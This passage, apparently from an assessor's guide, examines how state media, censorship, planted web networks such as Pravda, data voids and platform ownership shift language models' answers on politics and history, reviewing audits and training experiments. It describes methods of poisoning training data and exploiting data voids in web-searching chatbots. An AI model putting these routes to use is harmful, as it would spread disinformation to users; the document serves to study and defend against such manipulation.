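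This is a correlation among 37 countries, only ten of which are in the index's two least free categories. Those ten differ from Sweden in many ways besides control of the press. The team also notes that competition among news outlets can increase demand for negative stories, so part of the pattern may come from the Swedish press being critical rather than the Turkmen press being obedient.

### Rival explanations

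People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China's government. The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because scripted news had more effect than other news on similar subjects, and both had more than ordinary web pages. However, the ordinary pages, which contain the opinions of Chinese internet users, also made answers more favourable. Public opinion is also hard to separate from state control, since the government influences what people read and which criticisms they dare to post. The evidence supports an effect of state media but doesn't establish how much of the 75.3% comes from it.

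In the 37-country study, the team also asked about the United States and China, and generally did not find the same relationship with press freedom. If wording about governments were just more polite in some languages, answers in those languages should have been more favorable to foreign governments too. But this result cannot rule out ordinary patriotism, which also applies mainly to one's own country.

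Translation is a weaker explanation. The model judges compared each pair of answers twice, once in each language, so each answer was translated in one comparison. In the 37-country study, Claude's results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language, but the differences between groups of countries remained. Translation can also change a question's force, since a word like "autocrat" may be harsher in one language than in another. But the team used the same question templates for several countries, so this is unlikely to explain a gap that appears for China and not for Britain.

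Post-training is harder to rule out. A developer that works mainly in English might teach its model to be more critical, or more careful, in English than in Vietnamese. The gap would then come from the English answers, even if the Vietnamese records had no unusual influence. To test this, the team repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The results were similar, except for Claude Sonnet in the Chinese comparison. This suggests that English is not the main cause, but only the developers could compare their models before and after post-training.

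Post-training can also hide the influence of state media. When the team translated Llama's example answers into Chinese, the effect of scripted news became smaller. A developer could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. State media might still influence the answers, but comparing languages would no longer reveal it. A future audit that finds no gap will therefore be weak evidence that state media has no effect.

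Comparing a model with its rivals can help separate the developer's influence from that of the records. In the *Nature* study, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o in 99% of comparisons. *state media llm* later compared nine current models and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages. Spot checks suggested that its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". When a model favours a government in every language, its developer's choices have probably influenced it. The records are a likelier cause if an American model favours a government mainly in that government's language. Neither sign is conclusive, because a Chinese developer may also have trained its model on more Chinese text.

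### Favourable tone and false belief

Almost none of these results concern what happened in the past. The questions ask for opinions of leaders, institutions and political systems, and the judges chose which answer reflected better on the country, without checking whether it was true. A model's answers in the national language could contain both praise for a general and the fact that the general's soldiers killed 200 people.

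Some of the questions have partly factual answers, and these show how tone and accuracy can diverge. After extra pretraining, the Llama models were asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just. The copy trained on scripted news replied that they are, and that the government punishes misconduct. The copy trained on ordinary web pages also called them fair, and falsely added that China has a multi-party electoral system. Removing the state-coordinated text did not prevent a false claim favorable to the state.

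In its clearest test of facts, the team collected the recommended ages for 1,128 childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries, then asked three models when a child should receive each dose, using each country's language but not naming the country. The models most often gave the American age, whatever the language. For doses where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the health ministry's age about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17% if 98% did.

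The results on tone may therefore not apply to historical facts. A ministry might get a model to write warmly about the army in the national language but fail to change the death toll the model gives for a massacre that foreign newspapers covered well. An assessor can test for this with the same two-language method, scoring the answers for documented facts instead of favourable tone.

Li and colleagues tested a more factual kind of claim. They had four models search state media articles and then say which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Searching one country's state media moved answers toward that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Compared with answers given without a search, agreement with Wikipedia fell in eight of 16 set-ups and rose in two. Searching Wikipedia raised agreement in seven of eight set-ups, as expected,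 since Wikipedia was also the answer key. The experiment gives stronger evidence that state media can change a model's answers than that the new answers are false.

The same study shows how one-sided the available articles can be. Li and colleagues compared articles on many subjects from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media. They found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics related to Crimea, 95% to 99% of the facts they extracted from the English articles came from the Russian side. Coverage in the Russian and Ukrainian languages was much more balanced. These percentages exclude private newspapers and all other sources on Crimea, so they don't describe English coverage as a whole.

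Much of the disagreement was over how to describe the same event. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it. Such descriptions mattered more than figures in the bushfire experiment, and a favourable tone often depends on them. Tone is therefore relevant to historical belief, but an assessor needs to identify the factual claim a favourable description implies and test it separately.

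### What a censored press leaves out

A government can also change a corpus by preventing people from writing. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources.

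Baidu Baike had no pages on some historical subjects, including the "June 4th Incident" (the violent end of the 1989 Tiananmen protests) and Democracy Wall, where Beijing residents posted political demands in the late 1970s. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page on the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

The block also damaged Chinese Wikipedia, which was uncensored. Yang and Roberts cite research on an earlier block, in 2005, which found that contributions fell outside mainland China as well as inside, because the editors who still had access had fewer readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, so censorship had made the censored encyclopedia more attractive to developers who wanted a large Chinese corpus.

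Yang and Roberts measured the effect on software by comparing word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, words for democracy and protest were further from words such as "stability" and closer to words such as "chaos", while words for the Communist Party had more positive associations. The differences for the Party were large, at 1.05 and 1.39 standard deviations on two lists of positive and negative words. The differences for historical events were small, at 0.14 and 0.27, and only the 0.27 difference was statistically significant.

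The results for dissidents conflicted, with Baidu Baike's embeddings more negative about them on one word list and more positive on the other. Yang and Roberts suggest that the encyclopedia contained too little about these people to give their names clear associations. Of 18 such figures, 12 had more links on Chinese Wikipedia, despite its much smaller size. A government that removes its critics from the record may therefore leave a model with little information about them rather than a bias against them, and an audit that tests only tone could miss this.

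Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Word embeddings are also much simpler than modern chatbots. Neither encyclopedia makes up much of CulturaX, where Chinese Wikipedia accounts for 0.04% of the Chinese documents and all of Baidu's sites together account for about 0.1%.

Later work supports the general argument but does not directly measure the effect of missing text. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's commentary on the *Nature* study, argues that a ban on criticism leaves the training data less critical. The team's Llama experiment added state text but did not remove criticism, so it cannot separate the two effects. The removal experiments with OLMo 2 suggest that a model can often piece together a missing fact from other documents. A gap in Chinese-language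 text about the 1989 protests may matter less because so much exists in English, and even some censored Chinese models have learned the facts.

Text can also go missing because its owners withdraw it. Li and colleagues examined pages from state-funded media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in English web crawls. The share of these pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. From late 2024, the rise was mostly due to publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. If a newspaper blocks crawlers to protect its income, more of the crawled text on a subject may therefore come from a ministry that gives its articles away.

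The 93% is a share of state media pages, which made up only about 0.2% of all English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels class Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled, following a recent change. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

### A checklist for other countries

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most under three conditions. An assessor can turn these into checks on another country's press:

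- *Does it publish a critical mass of text on the subject?* What counts is text that crawlers can reach. Li and colleagues note that countries whose state media are mainly radio and television, such as India, are scarce in their data.
- *Does it express its main ideas in consistent wording?* The assessor can compare reports of the same event across outlets and years. If a ministry's phrase for a massacre appears unchanged in hundreds of newspapers, a model is more likely to learn it.
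- *Is the language scarce in training data, and do most of its speakers live in the country?* If both are true, the model has fewer other accounts in that language to learn from.

These conditions are hypotheses. The vaccine study supports the condition about where speakers live. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news, which fits the condition about wording, though the two kinds of articles may have differed in other ways.

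Li and colleagues' data can help with the first and third checks. The table gives state media's share of web pages in six languages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
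| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Hausa and Khmer have nearly the same share of state media, but almost all of the Hausa pages come from editorially independent outlets. Arabic and Khmer have similar shares of controlled media, but the governments that publish in Arabic often disagree with one another. Khmer is spoken mainly in Cambodia, so Khmer training data may contain fewer competing official accounts.

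Even the last column doesn't measure one government's power, because the controlled outlets that publish in Uyghur may include both Chinese state media and Radio Free Asia, a US government broadcaster that gives a very different account of Xinjiang. To calculate a topic share from these figures, the assessor still has to separate the pages by government and by event. The assessor should treat the result as a minimum, since most official wording in the Chinese corpus was on pages that no list of state outlets would include.

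## Judging content planted for web crawlers

A government can control its own newspapers, but not the foreign sites that supply most of an American model's training text. It can still publish on the open web, where crawlers and search engines may collect what it writes. Since early 2025, some researchers and journalists have argued that Russia is changing Western chatbots in this way through a group of websites called the Pravda network. For that to be true, crawlers or search engines must have collected the network's text, and chatbots must have answered differently because of it. The evidence that the text was collected is much better than the evidence that it changed the answers.

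### The network and its audience

The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the *Pravda* ("truth") network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project on Russian disinformation. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives the network's size as about 150 sites. The sites mostly republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

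Hardly anyone seems to read these articles. According to the online journal Riddle, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, found that the sites had almost no genuine traffic and almost no social media following. The nonprofit inferred that the network was probably built to manipulate AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes its report). Sadeghi and Blachez report that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

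The inference is plausible but indirect. A site with no readers may be a failed attempt to reach people. Dougan's talk is evidence that one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators did. The people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of cheap automated articles could help them do that whether or not any model learned from the articles. An assessor can leave the question of intent open, because text can affect a model whatever its publisher intended.

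### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found in their own test that only 5% of answers supported false claims. The breakdown below of NewsGuard's results comes from Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. Its percentages are consistent with 450 answers in total, three from each chatbot on each narrative.

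| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10, including less popular ones such as Pi and You.com | 4: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | On 15 false narratives from the network | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda articles |
| Answers | Apparently 450 | 416 |
| Main result | 34% repeated the narrative, 18% gave no answer, 48% debunked it | 5% supported the claim |
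| Answers that cited a Pravda site | Not in the summary figures | 8% |

The choice of prompts explains only part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues put each prompt to the chatbots 32 times, so the five prompts they took from NewsGuard produced 160 answers. Only 21 answers in the whole study supported a false claim. Even if all 21 had come from NewsGuard's prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%, well below 33%.

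Differences in scoring probably explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, which makes the first objection hard to check. The choice of chatbots could matter too. In the smaller study, Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of answers, while Copilot's rate in Switzerland was 3.8%, so a group of ten that included weaker products might easily have had a higher average.

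Both results are less precise than they would be if all the answers were independent, because each audit covered so few claims. With 416 independent answers, the margin of error on a result of 5% would be about 2 percentage points. With 32 answers to each of 13 prompts, and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, it would be nearly 7 points. The usual formula is also unreliable with so few prompts.

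NewsGuard's result is reasonable evidence that, in early 2025, people could often get chatbots to repeat these narratives, but poor evidence that the Pravda network was the cause. The network copies claims that are already on Russian state sites and social media, so a chatbot could have found the same claim there. The smaller study is evidence that four popular chatbots rarely endorsed such claims when asked in English, but it can't rule out a larger effect in other languages or in models trained later.

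### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids rather than successful grooming. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because their searches found little else. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were responses to the ten prompts about narrow or obscure claims, and none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited one. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, although about a third of the others presented the network's version as one side of conflicting reports.

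NewsGuard partly agrees. Its co-chief executive blamed data voids for the problem in a commentary published before the March 2025 audit (Crovitz, in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). The dispute is mostly about whether someone is exploiting the voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do so, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish without concentrating on neglected subjects. This is a fair argument about intent, but a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

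A fabricated story also tends to create its own void, because reliable outlets have no reason to report that something did not happen. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, gives the example of the false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used stolen aid to buy a named villa in Tuscany. Until a fact-checker hears of the rumour, nearly every page that connects Zelenskyy to the villa will repeat it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested ChatGPT for this weakness using invented claims on subjects with no existing coverage. This design avoids the main problem with the Pravda audits, since a chatbot is unlikely to have found an invented claim anywhere else.

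*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) is an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates the disinformation risk of news sites. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim, though many of these also warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of each model's 128 answers. These rates apply only to questions chosen for their lack of reliable coverage.

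One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia held the village. This kind of case may worry historians most, because a ministry's communiqué could remain the main source on a village's fate for decades.

### Audits since then

Newer audits suggest that chatbots handle well-known falsehoods better than obscure ones. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Kremlin-aligned accounts, for instance, blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, and all six chatbots corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. On average, the chatbots debunked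 the narratives about three-quarters of the time, with muddled answers counted as failures. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than traditional search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

Chatbots may have improved since NewsGuard's audit found 48% in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the audits used different narratives, chatbots and scoring.

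A single small outlet may be enough to distort AI models' answers. The British think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned organisation that the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created, and collected 3,000 answers from five models (Carl Miller, in *AI Manipulation*). About one answer in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, and another 31% used its narratives without naming the source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The models refuted them in 52% of answers.

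The largest of these audits suggests that Pravda is a minor source. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They work for a NATO-accredited strategic communications centre in Riga. They found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

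These results also suggest that data voids are not a complete explanation, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, however. A chatbot may cite a Russian ministry on a well-covered subject without repeating anything false, and repeat false claims mainly when it finds nothing better. Data voids therefore seem to explain false answers better than they explain citations.

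The researchers attribute the difference between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources, because exposure didn't rise before the election. The lack of a rise is weak evidence against interference, since a network that publishes at full volume all year wouldn't produce one either. *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media*, an earlier audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research group, found that almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. It also found that the language of the question made little difference, but Russian was not among the five languages it tested. An audit that leaves out the language a state mostly publishes in is likely to miss much of that state's influence.

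### What reached the training data

Nearly all of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they cannot show whether planted text changed a model during training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for such text in the Common Crawl archive. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

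That growth is fast, but it started from a very small base. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single release, and these were spread over several. If Olmo 3's first round of filters removed them at the average rate, about 6,000 would have remained, across every subject the network covers. DFRLab writes that this concentration will "almost certainly skew" models' future answers on Russian foreign policy, but a page count cannot establish that. The effect would depend on the network's share of the text about each disputed event, which must be tiny for the whole war but could be large for one village. DFRLab counted only the English site, and the share may be higher in languages with less text.

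DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, had memorised known articles, using their opening sentences. The test could not cover most of Pravda's output, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. Nobody has yet shown that a model learned a false belief from Pravda through training.

The test did work on a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article nearly word for word. DFRLab thinks the likely reason is that Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model had evidently trained on the text, but it may not have believed the claim, since a model without post-training will continue almost any document, true or false. The article is also not an example of flooding,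 because RT publishes under its own name and other sites may have copied the article.

Other operations were less successful. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising models. However, the campaign's claims could have influenced the model even if it cannot reproduce them.

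DFRLab introduces its findings by citing the 250-document experiment, which it says compromised the models' answers. But that experiment tested a hidden trigger, so its result can't be used to estimate how many Pravda articles it would take to change what a model believes.

A better test of the network's effect through training is now possible. Olmo 3's web text ends in 2024, when Common Crawl held very little from the English Pravda site. An open model could be trained in the same way on crawls from 2025 and 2026. It would be much stronger evidence if that model's answers differed from Olmo 3's with web search turned off, particularly about claims that few other sites had published. Comparing unrelated models is less informative. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web search on 14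 Russian propaganda narratives. Anthropic's Claude models scored best and Mistral's did poorly. But a model could score low because it tends to accept the premise of a loaded question, and the judge was itself a Claude model.

### China and commercial publicity

In the same audit, DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Google's threat researchers identified the group in 2024. Common Crawl had indexed many of the sites, but the article text was missing from every page DFRLab spot-checked, because the pages load it in a way the crawler doesn't support. The operators had apparently built the sites for people using browsers. The number of sites in an operation can therefore be a misleading measure of its effect on models.

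Press releases were more successful. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertising a documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge sites circulate such releases, but so do ordinary services such as PR Newswire, so the model may have learned this one from a source outside the covert network. Llama could also reproduce phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge, which suggests that routine commercial publicity can get through a large developer's filters.

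Companies already pay to influence chatbots' answers. Miller describes an industry called generative engine optimisation, which tries to make AI search tools find and cite a client's content. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the industry worldwide and quotes an estimate of $1.01 billion for the market in 2025. Most clients presumably want to sell something, but a mining company could use the same services to promote its own account of a dam collapse. An assessor should treat that account as seriously as a ministry's.

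### Blocking a site and changing a model

If a chatbot repeats a planted claim because it found the page in a search, its developer can exclude the site from future searches. The change takes effect at once, needs no retraining, and is easy to check by asking the same questions again. If the claim disappears when an assessor turns search off, the chatbot probably got it from search.

Blocking sites may do little to stop an AI system from agreeing with the claims they publish. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not measurably change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but a likely explanation is that the claims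 also appeared on unlisted sites. The group earns money by licensing such a list, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefit.

NewsGuard reports a much better result in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*. It says that adding two of its datasets to commercial models "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims. But NewsGuard was describing a use for its own data, and filters will naturally do best on claims that somebody has already identified.

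Planted claims can also reach chatbots through sites that no developer would want to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. Blocking the network would leave those Wikipedia articles in place. Developers also do not always block the sites they could. In 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned since 2022 (The Insider, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026).

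Blocking a site does not remove claims a model has already learned from it in training. DFRLab says the only fix is to retrain the model from scratch. That may be too pessimistic, since post-training sometimes weakens what a model learned from planted text. But the experiments with false capital cities suggest that a correction can fix direct answers and leave other damage, so it is safer to remove the text before training.

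*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove propaganda from the training data for its model of 34 European languages. Tilde excluded the Pravda network and other blocklisted sites but still found a good deal of propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It sorted that text into 200 topic groups and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. Tilde's justification is that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so what people publish about them is mostly one-sided.

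They did not test whether the filtering changed the model's answers, and they acknowledge that it may have removed valuable public discussion. For questions about the past, that loss could be serious, because such a filter also deletes what Russian-speaking historians, exiles and survivors have written about Soviet repression, including accounts that the Russian government would prefer nobody to read. The model would then have to learn that history from sources in other languages, and the filter would create a new data void where nobody has translated the accounts. A developer can reduce this risk by removing known propaganda sites but keeping independent Russian-language archives, which takes more work than deleting a whole topic.

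## Judging a takeover of a platform or encyclopedia

People who plant text on other people's sites have to get it past filters, and they cannot touch the records that are already there. The new owner of a platform or an encyclopedia can change existing records and decide who may copy them in future. A takeover does not by itself alter any model's account of the past, so an assessor should start by finding out what the new owner has gained:

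- *Does the buyer also own a model?* If it does, it can train that model on the records without needing another developer to collect them.
- *Can it shut out rivals?* If other developers lose access, their models have to learn about later events from other sources.
- *Can it delete, rank or rewrite old material?* A newspaper's owner can usually do all three. A social network's owner can easily delete or bury a user's post, but would find it harder to reword the post without anyone noticing.
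- *Do others hold earlier copies?* Copies limit the damage, because developers can still train on them and outsiders can use them to detect changes.

### X under one owner

Elon Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In March 2025, his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, acquired X in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion. Bensinger reported for Reuters, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, that the deal could make it easier to train Grok. Musk announced that the companies would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But Musk already controlled both companies, and Grok had been learning from X posts since 2023, so the deal mostly formalised an existing arrangement.

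X has changed hands again since then. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) lists X and Grok among the combined company's assets. The AI business became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). By October it was calling itself SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) covered both Grok and Grokipedia, the company's encyclopedia. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, but according to its *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, Musk's shares carry enough votes to elect a majority of the board. An inventory of record holders that names only the company will be out of date within months, so it should also name the person in control.

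X's terms of June 2025 also forbid outside developers to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models on its content, according to *X ban using its content or API* (Vidonne, 2025). Vidonne infers that X wanted to preserve the posts' competitive value for its own models, and perhaps to sell access to chosen partners. SpaceX's 2026 pitch to investors fits the first motive. Social Media Today reports that the company called Grok's access to X's posts, which it put at about 350 million a day, "proprietary" and a competitive advantage.

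That volume is a poor guide to X's power over what AI systems believe about any one event. Twitter launched in 2006, so it has no posts from witnesses during a massacre in 1975, and whatever users have written about it since competes with books and newspapers. For a shooting in 2024, the posts may include the only accounts from that day. Rivals could still get some of these accounts from news reports, but journalists quote only a small selection.

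X can delete those posts, suspend their authors, or rank the posts so low that few people or search tools find them. Nobody has publicly shown that X has used these powers to change what Grok says about the past, but such use would be hard to detect. Researchers hold partial copies of older posts, but Twitter ended most researchers' free access to its data in 2023, so outside copies of later posts are scarcer.

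European regulators have limited how X can use its users' posts, for reasons unrelated to history. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X for the European Union, went to court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In April 2025, two weeks after xAI bought X, the commission opened an inquiry into whether the training was lawful. Data-protection law gives people some control over information about themselves, but it does not require training data to be balanced. If a regulator made X remove all Europeans' posts from Grok's training data, Grok would be trained on less testimony about European events, and data-protection law would offer no remedy.

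### Reddit's licences

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has a similar collection but a different commercial interest. It has no leading model of its own, so it earns more by selling developers access than by refusing it. In 2024 it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI, and told investors that its early data licences were worth $203 million over two to three years. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, accusing the company of taking posts without a licence.

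This arrangement is better for plurality than X's, since at least two competing developers can train models on the same posts. But it still favours rich companies, because a university that wants to train an open model with training data that outsiders could search may not be able to afford a licence.

Reddit also shows that people other than a platform's owner can have power over its records. In June 2023 volunteer moderators made thousands of forums private to protest new charges for access to Reddit's data, and years of discussion disappeared from public view for days or longer. Reddit had recently cut off Pushshift, a project that had been archiving its posts for years. Researchers kept Pushshift's earlier copies, so an assessor can still compare a current thread about a disputed event with an older version if the thread is old enough to be in them.

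### What merger reviewers ask

Merger authorities in the United States and the European Union mainly ask whether a deal would reduce competition. That can cover part of the problem. If rival chatbots rely heavily on a platform's posts, a reviewer can object that the buyer would cut off their access. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in 2020, it required Google to keep European users' health data out of its advertising business for at least ten years. A reviewer could in principle impose a similar condition on training data, such as a duty to keep licensing an archive to other developers.

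A competition reviewer has little reason to ask whether a buyer will delete or rewrite old posts, because a buyer can do either without affecting prices or market shares. Deals like xAI's purchase of X may not even be reviewed for their effect on competition, because US law exempts many transactions between companies that the same person already controls from advance notification, and combining two of Musk's companies removed no independent competitor.

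Media law comes closer, since ministers in the United Kingdom can intervene in newspaper mergers to protect the accurate presentation of news and a plurality of views. But legislators wrote that test for future news coverage, and applying it to an archive of old posts would stretch its meaning. An assessor should therefore not take a merger's approval as evidence that anyone has examined what will happen to the records. Disclosure laws don't require that examination either, since they require at most a summary of the material a developer has already used.

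### The plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Musk wrote on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. His stated reason was that models trained on uncorrected data learn "far too much garbage". Days earlier, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said Grok was parroting the legacy media.

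AI developers commonly clean and rewrite training text, as they did for the Olmo 3 corpus. Musk's plan was unusual because of its scale and because he had just objected to a model's account of recent events. Neither Musk in his post nor xAI in anything it published explained who would decide what counted as an error.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the ruling party rewrites old newspapers. He explained the plan by arguing that leading models give similar, middle-of-the-road answers because their developers train them on much the same internet text. In his view, an owner who wants a model with different opinions would have to change that text, since fine-tuning would probably make the model less accurate. His explanation of why models give similar answers is plausible. It is less certain that an owner would have to change the text,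 because Chinese developers have used post-training to change models' political answers without rewriting the web.

Marcus also doubted that the plan would work, because the internet is too large to rewrite by hand and it would be hard to automate the job in a way that satisfied Musk. A model trained on altered text might also do worse on other tests, which Musk might not accept.

### What Grokipedia copied and what it rewrote

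Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is the closest thing to a public trial of the plan. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that Musk said programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". This instruction is close to the wording of the June plan, applied to a single reference work.

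Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within three days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, as Wikipedia's licence permits. These were nearly the same as the originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is identical. The rest averaged 0.77, though some were also word-for-word copies, including one that reproduced a Wikipedia typo. Triedman works part-time for an arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation but did this research independently.

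Grok was more likely to rewrite articles on controversial subjects. The notice was missing from 93% of articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, compared with 44% of all articles. Most articles on history, warfare and politics also lacked it, while most on biology, computing and sport had it. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that an article was more likely to be a rewrite if it had many references, or if editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. After the researchers accounted for these other factors, highly popular articles were more likely to be plain copies. Grok would therefore probably have copied an article on a famous, settled battle, but rewritten one on a massacre whose death toll editors were still disputing.

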